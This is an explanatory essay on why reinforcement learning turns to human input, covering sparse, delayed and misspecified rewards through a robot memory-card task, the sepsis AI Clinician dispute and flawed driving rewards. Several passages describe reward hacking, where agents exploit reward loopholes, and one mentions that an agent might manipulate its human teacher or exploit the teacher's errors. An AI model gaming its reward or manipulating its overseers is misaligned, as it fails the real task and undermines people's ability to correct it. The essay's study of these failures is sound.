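# Why reinforcement learning turns to human input: sparse, delayed and hard-to-specify rewards

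## What does a reward function do, and what is the case for asking people?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring in the largest total reward. In supervised learning, someone has to supply the right answer for every training example, whereas reinforcement learning only requires a way to score what happens, so nobody needs to know the right action in advance. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go, robots that handle objects, and the language models behind chatbots.

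However, everything the system learns depends on the score, and a good score is hard to obtain outside games. Much research therefore brings people into the training. They show the system what to do, take over when it goes wrong, rate its attempts, or say which of two attempts was better.

### The vocabulary, with a memory card

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm to push a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. The robot has to line the card up with narrow openings at both ends of the slot and then press it down with the right force. Slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it not fully inserted.

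The *agent* is the learner, here the software that drives the arm. The *environment* is everything outside the software, including the motors, the card and the board. At each step the agent receives a *state*, a description of the situation made up of camera images and the arm's readings of its own position and movement. It responds with an *action*, here a commanded motion of the gripper. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training aims to improve it. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position to success or a time limit.

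The *reward function* gives the agent a number after each step. Luo and colleagues chose the barest kind: a positive reward when the card is in, and zero at every other moment. The agent does not try to maximise the next reward. It tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99. A card that goes in at step 50 then yields a return of about 0.61, and one that goes in at step 120 yields about 0.30, so the agent does better by being quick. With γ at exactly 1, both attempts yield 1 and the agent gains nothing by being quick, so in choosing γ the designer is also deciding how much speed matters.

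A reward represents the wishes of someone other than the agent. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), the preferences belong to a designer, who passes a signal to a separate learner and may observe more than the learner does. In the motherboard task, there are several steps between the wish and the signal. The engineers want a working computer, but they count an attempt as successful if the card sits fully in the slot without triggering the lock, because an unlocked card is easy to pull out for the next attempt. The reward comes from a classifier, a trained program that decides from camera images whether the card is in. To train such a classifier, operators steer the arm through the equivalent of about ten attempts and collect some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. Its accuracy on test data is generally above 95%.

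In this case, the classifier's favourable verdict corresponded to a fully seated card and a working computer, which booted after the arm completed the whole assembly. But the three can differ, and training uses only the verdict.

### Sparse, delayed and misspecified rewards

A reward is *sparse* when it is zero almost everywhere. *RDA* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, uses the word in its current sense, where the agent receives 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The study treats this setting as the lower bound for its comparisons and puts *dense* rewards at the upper end. Experts write these dense rewards by hand, typically combining a bonus for success with credit for getting closer to the goal. With a sparse reward, every attempt scores zero until an untrained arm happens to seat the card, so the score doesn't distinguish a near miss from a wild swing.

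A *delayed* reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. Researchers often mention sparse and delayed rewards together, and many tasks have both, but a task can have one without the other. If only one of a million slot machines pays out, and it pays immediately, the reward is sparse but not delayed. When a vat of bacteria brews a useful chemical, a sensor can report the rate of production every minute, but that rate may reflect a temperature the controller set hours before. Feedback is then frequent but delayed, which makes it hard to work out which earlier action to credit.

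A *misspecified* reward ranks some behaviours differently from how the designer, or the people affected, would rank them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) writes the designer's real preferences as r\* and the reward that the agent optimises as r̂, a proxy that approximates r\* because real preferences are complex and hard to state exactly. *CueLearner* (2025), which presents a method for training robots from relative feedback, gives two practical reasons why a reward can be hard to specify. The task may be ambiguous, or the robot may lack measurements that would make the reward easy to write. For example, a program can read how deep the card sits in the slot directly from a simulator, but a robot at a real workbench may have only pictures.

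A reward is easy to get wrong. Suppose a designer wants the card inserted in the slot undamaged, and so adds 0.1 to the reward for every step on which the card is intact. Episodes end at success or after 200 steps, and there is no discounting. An arm that inserts the card at step 50 gets 5 for keeping it intact and 1 for success, a return of 6. An arm that holds the card safely in the air until time runs out gets 20. Both terms describe something the designer wants, but the best policy is to hover until the last step and only then insert the card, for a return of 21.

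Suppose the arm could practice without limit. If the reward is correct but sparse or delayed, the policy with the highest return is still the one the designer wants, and enough practice of the right kind will find it. If the reward is misspecified, the arm will become very good at hovering instead. More data, better exploration or a faster computer can fix slow learning, but when the reward is wrong, they only make the system learn the wrong behavior more reliably.

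### The argument in five premises

The case for human input joins these faults into a dilemma and then offers a way out of it. It rests on five claims:

1. The reward that is right is often rare or late.
2. Richer written rewards, which would be easier to learn from, tend to misstate the aim.
3. People can show or recognise good behaviour that they cannot write down.
4. Their input can be turned into a learning signal.
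5. Their judgement is reliable enough to be trained on.

Surveys of the field give similar reasons for using human feedback. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) start from the observation that success is hard to define and measure in many applications. A sparse success signal may also be poorly suited to learning, so designers reshape it to make learning easier. The reshaped reward tends to reinforce behaviour that merely accompanies success, and the agent finds the loopholes. The survey instead proposes letting a person define the objective and refine it during training. It adds that people can judge behaviour they cannot perform well themselves, which makes feedback easier to give than demonstrations.

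Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that research environments come with a built-in reward, while in many real applications the reward is absent or difficult to specify. They describe a reward given only for reaching a goal state as extremely sparse and inefficient. Writing a richer reward by hand is laborious, and a poorly written one can lead to reward hacking, where the agent scores well on the reward but fails at the task. The standard method they describe for learning from human input is to fit a reward model to people's demonstrations or preferences, then train an agent on it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, also consider human involvement particularly advantageous where the reward function is "challenging or impossible to define".

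The fifth premise gets the least support in these opening arguments. Kaufmann and colleagues come closest to defending it when they write that human feedback is "often more closely aligned with the true objective than manually specified rewards". But feedback could be better aligned than those rewards and still be a poor thing to train on. They also report that researchers dispute how well the approach works, since an agent might learn to manipulate its teacher or to exploit errors in the teacher's judgement. One of Taylor's starting assumptions in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* (2023) is that people are willing and able to help, "even if they are fallible". That is enough for some purposes, depending on what the people are there to do.

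Taylor also points out that reward functions currently come from people. An engineer who types "1 on success, 0 otherwise" has already put human judgement into the system. Human input is therefore present either way, and the choice is about what form it takes (a formula fixed in advance, or demonstrations, corrections and verdicts), who gives it, and how often.

### Guidance and specification

People in these systems help the learner reach a goal that is already defined (*guidance*) or give input that defines the goal (*specification*).

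Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separated the designer's goals from the goals given to the agent, and argued that a well-chosen internal reward can improve performance by the designer's own measure. A perfect agent could work from the designer's objective directly, but real agents have limited time and computing power and may do better with a different signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, distinguish two roles of reward, defining a task and guiding the agent as it learns that task, and credit the distinction to Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*. Human input that replaces or supplements a reward takes on both roles.

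The memory-card system uses people for both specification and guidance, and the same operator often does both. Before training, people specify the task by supplying the examples of success and failure from which the classifier learns. During training, an operator guides the arm by watching it and taking over with a hand controller when it gets stuck or is about to go wrong, often at first and less as the policy improves. The agent learns from the operator's movements along with its own experience, but the classifier still determines what counts as success. Luo and colleagues point out that they use reinforcement learning to optimise the policy on these corrections, whereas an earlier method of the same type simply trained the policy to copy them.

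A clumsy correction gives the agent some poor experience, which slows learning, but the reward can expose that experience as poor, and the delay shows up in the success rate. Luo and colleagues also warn operators against repeatedly steering the arm all the way to success in long interventions, because the agent then overestimates how well it is doing and training can become unstable. Bad guidance leaves the goal unchanged, whereas a mistake in labelling the examples changes what the system learns to do. Suppose the labellers mark a card as inserted when only one end has gone in. The classifier learns to accept half-seated cards, and the arm learns to deliver them. The success rate would not reveal the mistake and would still climb towards 100%, because the classifier counts half-seated cards as successes. Someone has to check the result against the true task measure, for instance by trying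 to boot the computer.

The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Practice on a real robot is limited, so when several ways of inserting the card earn the same reward, the arm may well settle on the one its operator favoured. Guidance can affect the final policy wherever the reward scores different behaviours equally, and a reward that omits something important will score some behaviours equally when it shouldn't.

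Researchers often conflate specification and guidance. Retzlaff and colleagues recommend human involvement where a reward cannot be defined, which is a reason for specification, but also describe experts who rule out certain actions to make the model learn faster, which is guidance. This does little harm in a survey but matters more in the design of a method. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its reward as "partially specified" and open to additions from human feedback. Yet it adds the feedback by the principles of potential-based shaping, a technique designed to leave the best policy unchanged. If the best policy does stay the same, the feedback can only have helped the robot reach the goal it already had, not supplied a missing part of that goal.

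The same ambiguity affects what we can conclude from an experiment. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to move an object past obstacles, using a reward based partly on brain recordings. People's brains produce a characteristic electrical response when they notice an error. A classifier estimated the probability of that response, and the arm received a higher reward when the probability was low. They say they tried this because sparse or delayed rewards hinder exploration, and the method worked as guidance. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of test runs, compared with none with the sparse reward alone and 54% with a dense, hand-written reward.

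Kim and colleagues also make a claim about specification, but their experiment gives it little support. The arm took less direct paths than the arm with the dense reward, and they explain this by saying that the aim was to match users' implicit preferences, such as a wish for more clearance around objects. The recordings came from an existing dataset of twelve people who had watched a robot in a different experiment, so none of them had seen this arm's paths. The researchers judged the paths by how close they were to a route they had fixed beforehand.

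An argument for having people guide the learner needs different premises from an argument for having them define its goal. If the only problem is that the right reward comes rarely or late, the learner needs guidance, which can come from anything that gets it to the goal. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu et al. (2026) present human intervention as an answer to sparse rewards and hard exploration. They object that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long a person can keep watch, and propose a system that makes the corrections without one. They can replace the person without changing the task's definition because the person never supplied it. An argument for letting people define the goal has to show that written rewards misstate it and that people recognise it when they see it. People must also be much more reliable in this role, since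 no separate reward remains to correct them.

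## Why do sparse and delayed rewards make learning slow?

Sparse rewards slow learning because the agent rarely sees a success, and delayed rewards slow it because the agent can't tell which of its actions caused a success. The two problems differ mathematically and have different remedies.

### Finding the first success

Suppose a robot has to make 20 choices in a row, each between one right option and one wrong one. The reward is 1 if all 20 choices are right and 0 otherwise. A robot that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. If an attempt takes one minute and the robot never stops, that many attempts take about two years and give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Reaching a 95% chance takes about six years.

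The robot learns almost nothing in the meantime, because an attempt with 19 right choices gets the same return of zero as an attempt with none.

A modest improvement in each single choice would change the picture completely:

| Chance of getting each choice right | Successes | Average wait at one attempt a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 2 years |
| 60% | 1 in 27,351 | 19 days |
| 80% | 1 in 87 | an hour and a half |
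| 90% | 1 in 8 | 8 minutes |

When rewards are sparse, nearly all of the training time passes before the agent receives any reward it can learn from. Starting with a policy slightly better than random therefore saves far more time than a faster learning algorithm could.

### Crediting the right action

Once a reward arrives, the agent has to work out which earlier actions earned it. Researchers call this *credit assignment*. Many algorithms handle it by keeping an estimate V(s) for each state s, the return the agent can expect from there onwards. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, the agent corrects the estimate after every step:

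V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state the agent reaches, γ is the discount factor, and α is a step size that limits how far one experience can move the estimate. The agent compares the return it expected from s with the reward it received plus the discounted return it now expects from s′.

In the 20-choice task, every estimate begins at zero. The first success raises only the estimate for the state just before the final choice, because no other step led directly to a reward or to a state with a positive estimate. The next success also raises the estimate for the state before that. The starting state's estimate first rises at the twentieth success, and with a learning rate α of 0.1 and no discounting, it rises to only 10⁻²⁰. Engineers speed this up by replaying stored successes many times, or by correcting each estimate using rewards from several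 steps ahead.

The agent could instead wait for the end of the episode and credit every action with the whole return. A single success then raises all 20 estimates. But the whole return also reflects luck and every other action in the episode, so the estimates have high variance, and the agent needs many episodes to average out the noise. Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients survive, and a better dose on the first morning would raise that to 81%. Even in a perfectly randomised comparison of this one decision, the hospital would need about 12,500 patients on each dose before the difference reached twice its standard error.

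Discounting reduces this noise but also weakens the signal. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 500 steps after an action adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to that action's value, so an error of 0.01 in the estimate would hide it. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the contribution to about 0.61, but it also brings back the noise from 500 steps of other events.

### Delays in practice

In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester list nine obstacles to moving reinforcement learning from research problems to working systems, including delayed rewards, unspecified reward functions, scarce data and safety limits. They note that rewards in online advertising and drug therapy may take months to arrive. On a recommendation service, it can take weeks to find out whether a user made use of a suggested item. These systems also tend to be slow or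 expensive to run, so the agent can't make up for a weak signal with millions of attempts.

In a follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of delayed rewards alone. They trained two leading algorithms on four simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to walking with a humanoid body, and withheld each reward for between 0 and 100 steps. On most tasks, performance dropped clearly only at 100 steps, and delayed observations and actions hurt performance more than delayed rewards did. On humanoid walking, however, performance fell quickly as the reward delay grew. The researchers attribute this to the complexity of the body, which makes it less obvious which action deserves the credit.

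This result is milder than the usual complaints about delay suggest, but the test was also mild. These tasks give a reward at every step, so the agent still received a steady stream of scores, all late by the same amount. By contrast, when the reward is a patient's survival, the agent receives a single score at the end of a long treatment.

### Survival as the reward: the sepsis case

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Doctors in intensive care support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The best dose and timing of each remain uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) applied reinforcement learning to the records of 17,083 admissions at one teaching hospital to look for better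 doses.

The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's treatment into four-hour steps. At each step, they used 48 variables to assign the patient to one of 750 states, and the action was one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. The only reward came at the end and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. From the records, they estimated how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another, then calculated the policy with the highest expected return. This calculation passes value back from the outcome to the early doses without requiring new patients.

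The average record has only about 14 steps, so discounting does little harm here. The problem is that the training records hold only about ten steps for each pair of state and action. Comparing this directly with the 12,500 patients above would be too harsh, because the method pools information across states, but ten is still very few.

Using records from 128 other hospitals, the researchers estimated the value of the learned policy at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the recommended doses.

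Nobody had treated a patient according to this policy, so its value had to come from records of what doctors did. The researchers used weighted importance sampling, which gives each record a weight:

w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ|sₜ)

Each factor compares how likely the new policy and the doctors were to choose the recorded action aₜ in state sₜ. Records in which the doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends therefore count much more than the others. If the two agree at each step with probability 0.6, independently of the other steps, they agree through all 14 steps in about one record in 1,300. At that rate, fewer than three of the 3,417 patients the researchers used to choose their final model would have records that match throughout. Multiplying probabilities over many steps, which makes a first success so rare, also leaves very few records on which to judge a new policy.

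Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the 500 models built for the original AI Clinician paper, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. They argued that the evaluation ignored hard cases. When a very sick patient died despite good care, the death counted against the doctors but not against a policy that would have acted differently. They also objected to rewarding survival alone, because without any short-term reward the system could not learn that vasopressors correct low blood pressure. Their own version of the system recommended nothing for a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours.

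Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) pointed out in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the critics' version used a different model, hourly steps and a smaller, sicker group of patients. One patient's chart from that version is therefore weak evidence about the original. They attribute the no-drug policy's result to the weighting, which discards everyone who received a drug, so the policy's score comes from the healthiest patients. They argue that the AI Clinician cannot have benefited in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave. That answers the crudest form of the objection, but it doesn't show that the few records that match the AI Clinician's advice are typical of sick patients.

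Komorowski and colleagues made the stronger case about which reward to use. They cite trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival. They chose survival as the reward because it is what matters to patients, and accepted that the reward would be delayed. They also described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

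Later work has mostly moved towards rewards that arrive earlier. According to *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026), the commonly used reward for sepsis now includes a score for organ failure and the level of lactate in the blood, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) sets γ at 0.7 to favour immediate and short-term effects, so an outcome ten steps away keeps less than 3% of its weight. Both choices make learning easier but move the goal away from survival.

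Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, combined the two kinds of reward to learn when patients already on norepinephrine should also get vasopressin. Their reward mixed death in hospital with hourly changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and drug dose. In records from 227 hospitals, the learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. The odds of death were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule.

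Earlier randomised trials of similar drugs give reason to distrust that figure. *ABC'S of AI* (2026) compares it with those trials, which together found a 5% lower risk of death, with a margin of error that includes no benefit. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (November 2026) also reported that earlier use of vasopressin does not lower mortality. Randomised trials in this area tend to compare fixed strategies. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, for instance, compares a low norepinephrine threshold for starting vasopressin with a high one. If starting earlier makes no difference overall, that counts against advice to start the drug in almost everyone, but it leaves open whether a rule that chooses the time for each patient would help.

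Trials have not supported the AI Clinician's general preference for vasopressors over fluids either. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (2026), a systematic review, found two large randomised trials in which starting vasopressors early did not improve survival. Neither trial tested the AI Clinician's individual recommendations.

The worry about hard cases has since gained some support from a system that doesn't use reinforcement learning. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts each treatment's risk of death from similar past patients. They evaluated it with the same weighting method on 6,928 patients, and overall its recommendations scored better than the doctors' decisions. But the estimated advantage disappeared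 among patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems, the cases where doctors most need help, and the drop was statistically significant.

All these methods also assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) calls this an assumption "which is rarely true". A doctor may raise a dose because the patient looks worse than the records show, and the learner then associates the higher dose with death. Eight years after the AI Clinician, *From Protocols to Phenotypes* (2026) finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

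### Remedies that need no human teacher

Researchers have proposed many ways to cope with rare or late rewards without human help, but Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021) found in *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* that most tests of these methods had been run in simulation.

*Hindsight experience replay* describes a way to learn from failed attempts. Suppose a robot has to push a puck to a marked spot and leaves it 30 centimetres to the left. Under the sparse reward, the attempt scores zero. The algorithm stores the attempt again with the goal changed to where the puck stopped, so the attempt now counts as a success. The policy takes the goal as an input, so it gradually learns to push pucks to many places, eventually including the marked one. The method requires goals that a program can change and check, and the goals reached by accident must resemble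 the intended one. A robot that moves a memory card around in mid-air can learn to reach any point there without learning to press the card into a slot. The method fails entirely for sepsis treatment, because relabelling a death as the goal produces data on how patients die and very little on how to keep them alive.

An *exploration bonus* is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, for example β/√N(s), where N(s) counts the visits to state s and β sets the size of the bonus. How much it helps depends on what the agent can observe. If a wrong choice in the 20-choice task ends the attempt at once, every right choice leads to a new state, and an agent that remembers what worked fails at most 20 times before it succeeds. But if the task gives no sign of progress until the end, like a combination lock, all 1,048,576 sequences are equally unfamiliar. Never repeating a sequence cuts the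 average wait from two years to one. Bonuses can also keep an agent occupied with endless, useless novelty, such as a screen of random static. Trying something only because it is new may also damage a real machine or harm a real patient.

*Return redistribution* deals with delay by spreading a late reward over the earlier steps. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe one such method, RUDDER, by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, which is guaranteed to keep the same best policy. RUDDER trains a network to predict the final return from the episode so far, then uses each change in the prediction as the reward for that step. If the predicted chance of success rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after an action, the agent immediately receives a reward of 0.2. The method improved results on Atari games with long delays. The network has to learn from both successes and failures, so the method can't help an agent that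 has never succeeded. The predictions can also mislead. If sicker patients get more of a drug for reasons missing from the records, the predicted chance of survival drops when the drug is given, and the agent is penalized for giving it even if the drug did no harm.

Designers can also use *intermediate outcomes*, early events that tend to predict the late one. Mann and colleagues did this for recommendation systems, where a user's first responses arrive long before the final result. This works if the early event carries most of the information about the late one. In the blood pressure trials it didn't, and the treatment improved the early measure but worsened survival. The danger is smaller when the early event only helps to predict the late reward than when the designer adds it to the reward and the agent starts to pursue it for its own sake.

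*Simulation* makes attempts faster and lets many run at once. A thousand simulated robots running at 100 times normal speed would complete the two years of attempts in about ten minutes. But this speeds up learning only by a fixed factor, while the average number of attempts needed doubles with every added choice. With 40 choices instead of 20, the same thousand robots would need about 21 years on average.

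A simulator must also be right about actions that nobody has tried, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that real systems rarely come with a good one. The AI Clinician's table of probabilities is a kind of simulator. To show that it was accurate, Komorowski and colleagues generated 2.5 million imaginary patients, whose mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. But those patients received the doctors' usual treatment, so the match shows that the table reproduces the results of that treatment, not that it is accurate under the new policy.

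### Long tasks for language-model agents

The same arithmetic applies to language models trained to act as agents, for instance by searching files, editing code and running tests over many steps. Often the only reward comes at the end, if the finished work passes a check. Such a model starts far ahead of the random robot because it has already learned from a vast amount of human writing. Suppose it gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It completes a 20-step task in 36% of attempts, which gives it plenty to learn from. On a 200-step task, it succeeds about once in 28,500 attempts. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the decline is less steep, but longer tasks still tend to earn rewards less often.

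One common training method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same task several times and raises the probability of attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. With a 1% success rate and groups of eight, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups. Developers can start with easier tasks or sample more attempts, which takes more computing.

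Delay causes a separate problem in the same setting because the method, in its basic form, gives every step in an attempt the same credit. If an agent finds the bug, writes a correct fix and then breaks something else in its last edit, it gets a failing score, and training makes all of those steps less likely. Scoring the steps separately would help, but that requires a person or system that can identify the good ones.

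A person can often supply that knowledge. An operator who sees a memory card tilting in the gripper knows the attempt is going wrong well before the classifier returns a zero. With sepsis, it is much less clear that anyone knows early on whether treatment is going wrong. In an experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, an expert panel rated as optimal only 47% of the treatments that critical care physicians chose for complex cases without AI advice. On average, the physicians spread their choices over nearly eight different treatments per case. Their ratings could reach a learner within minutes instead of 90 days, but the learner would then be training on doctors' opinions about survival rather than on whether patients survived.

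## Why is it hard to write down what one wants?

It takes 90 days to find out whether a sepsis patient has survived, but survival is easy to state as a goal. Good driving is very hard to express as a number, even though most people can recognise it within minutes. Researchers have tried many times to do so. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on training cars by reinforcement learning and closely examined the reward functions in ten of them.

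### What a driving reward has to cover

A drive can go well or badly in many ways. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside. The designer has to measure all of these and combine them into one number.

Even progress is hard to measure. The most obvious measure, the fraction of the route completed, gives the same average score to a car that always stops halfway and a car that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. Most passengers would much prefer the second car. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert these into a common unit.

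One way to combine such things is to put a price on each. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km ride is worth a total of $10 to everyone involved, one death cancels out the benefit of 1.16 million rides.

The weights also depend on whose interests count. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and people who live along the road want different things from the same car, and driving customs differ between regions. Knox and colleagues suggest that an ideal design might need many reward functions, or one that accounts for context.

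Designers have no accepted way to evaluate a reward function once they have chosen it. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a reward function matches the interests of the people affected. Designers usually train a policy, watch what it does and adjust the reward by trial and error. This makes it hard to find the source of a problem, since a car that keeps crashing may have a bad reward or may have learned badly.

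Much of a drive's value depends on whether the car arrives, so the most important feedback comes late. This tempts designers to add hints about how to drive, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane.

### A crash or a parked car?

Knox and colleagues tested the published reward functions by comparing the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. They assume that everyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car. They could score only nine of the ten reward functions, because a collision appears to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crashed drive a higher return.

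The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives 1 point for every metre of progress and 0.05 for every km/h of added speed. It deducts 2 if the car moves completely into the other lane and 0.00002 if a collision destroys the car. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, moves into the other lane and crashes halfway gets 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while a parked car gets 0. Another reward in the review adds the car's speed in km/h to its score ten times a second and deducts 100 for hitting a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the car gains 100 points in a sixth of a second.

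Under these rewards, a car that could drive perfectly would still finish the CARLA route, because a completed drive earns 1,003 and a crash ends the attempt. The problem is that even the crashed drive earns more than staying parked, so a car that can't drive perfectly does better by setting off, however likely it is to crash.

The scores are estimates because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, stopping rules and step length. Knox and colleagues got the missing details from the researchers and assumed routes and speeds where necessary. One of the seven rewards comes from a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody. But reasonable changes to these assumptions would not close a gap as large as 501 to 0.

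### How many crashes does a reward tolerate?

A reward that prefers the parked car can still be far too tolerant of crashes. Suppose a completed drive scores +100, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −400. Let p be the probability that a drive succeeds. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

100p − 400(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.8. The reward therefore favours driving as long as fewer than one drive in five ends in a crash. On a 10 km route, the break-even point is four completed drives for every crash, plus the 5 km the car covers before crashing, or one crash every 45 km.

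A penalty of 400 looks severe next to a reward of 100, but it has to be much larger to demand safe driving:

| Crash penalty | Break-even success rate | Distance per crash on a 10 km route |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80% | 45 km |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 1,005 km |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 10,005 km |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 100,005 km |

If a reward function is to allow only one crash per 100,000 km, the crash penalty must be almost a million, or ten thousand times the reward for a completed drive.

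Knox and colleagues applied this test to the two reward functions that scored the parked car higher. The stricter one subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second and at least 500 for a crash, with the crash penalty rising with speed. It still tolerates a crash every 1.02 km, while the other tolerates one every 110 metres.

They then compared the rewards with rough estimates of how often American drivers crash. Even the strictest of the nine would allow a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

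A reward's tolerance for crashes can also depend on settings that seem unrelated to safety. In the strictest reward, a parked car loses points until time runs out, which Knox and colleagues assume happens after 120 seconds. If the limit were 240 seconds, a parked car would lose twice as many points, and by the same calculation the reward would tolerate a crash about every 420 metres, even with the same crash penalty.

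A heavy penalty for crashing may teach the car not to move at all. With a penalty of a million, a car that still crashes on one drive in ten can expect about −99,910 from driving and 0 from staying parked. If it stays parked because that scores better, it never gets the practice it needs to improve.

Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves. The definition of the task shouldn't change just because the learner is still bad at it. This answer is sound in principle, but they left showing that a car can learn this way to future work. A reward strict enough to be right can also slow learning, which gives designers a reason to choose a lenient one.

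This case only partly supports the premise that people can recognise good behaviour they can't write down. Anyone can see that a crash is worse than a parked car, and a handful of such judgements would have exposed the flaw in seven of the nine rewards. But people can't judge how large the crash penalty should be by watching a car drive. A car that crashes once every 50,000 km on average probably won't crash in 100 hours of video at 50 km/h, and neither will one that is twice as safe.

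### Can every goal be written as a reward?

In the driving example, a suitable penalty exists but is hard to find. For some other goals, no reward of the usual kind is suitable.

Reinforcement learning generally assumes what Richard Sutton called the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. This is trivially true if the goal is to follow one particular policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) explains that the designer can then give +1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and −1 otherwise. But this requires the designer to know the right action in every state, which reinforcement learning is meant to make unnecessary.

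Abel and colleagues considered richer goals, such as a set of acceptable policies that should all score equally well and better than every other policy. They proved that some of these goals have no *Markov* reward, meaning one that depends only on the present step. In one example, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

A small case shows why. Suppose a delivery van passes depot A and then depot B, and should refuel at exactly one of them. The state records only which depot the van is at. Let a₁ and a₀ be the rewards for refuelling and not refuelling at A, and b₁ and b₀ the same rewards at B. Without discounting, the returns are:

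- refuel only at A: a₁ + b₀
- refuel only at B: a₀ + b₁
- refuel at both: a₁ + b₁
- refuel at neither: a₀ + b₀

The returns of the two good plans add up to a₁ + a₀ + b₁ + b₀, and so do those of the two bad plans. If both good plans get the highest possible return, both bad plans must get it too. The designer can fix this by adding a fuel gauge to the state, so the reward at B can depend on whether the van has already refuelled.

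Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A reward that is right in a driving simulator can therefore be wrong on a real road, even if the goal stays the same.

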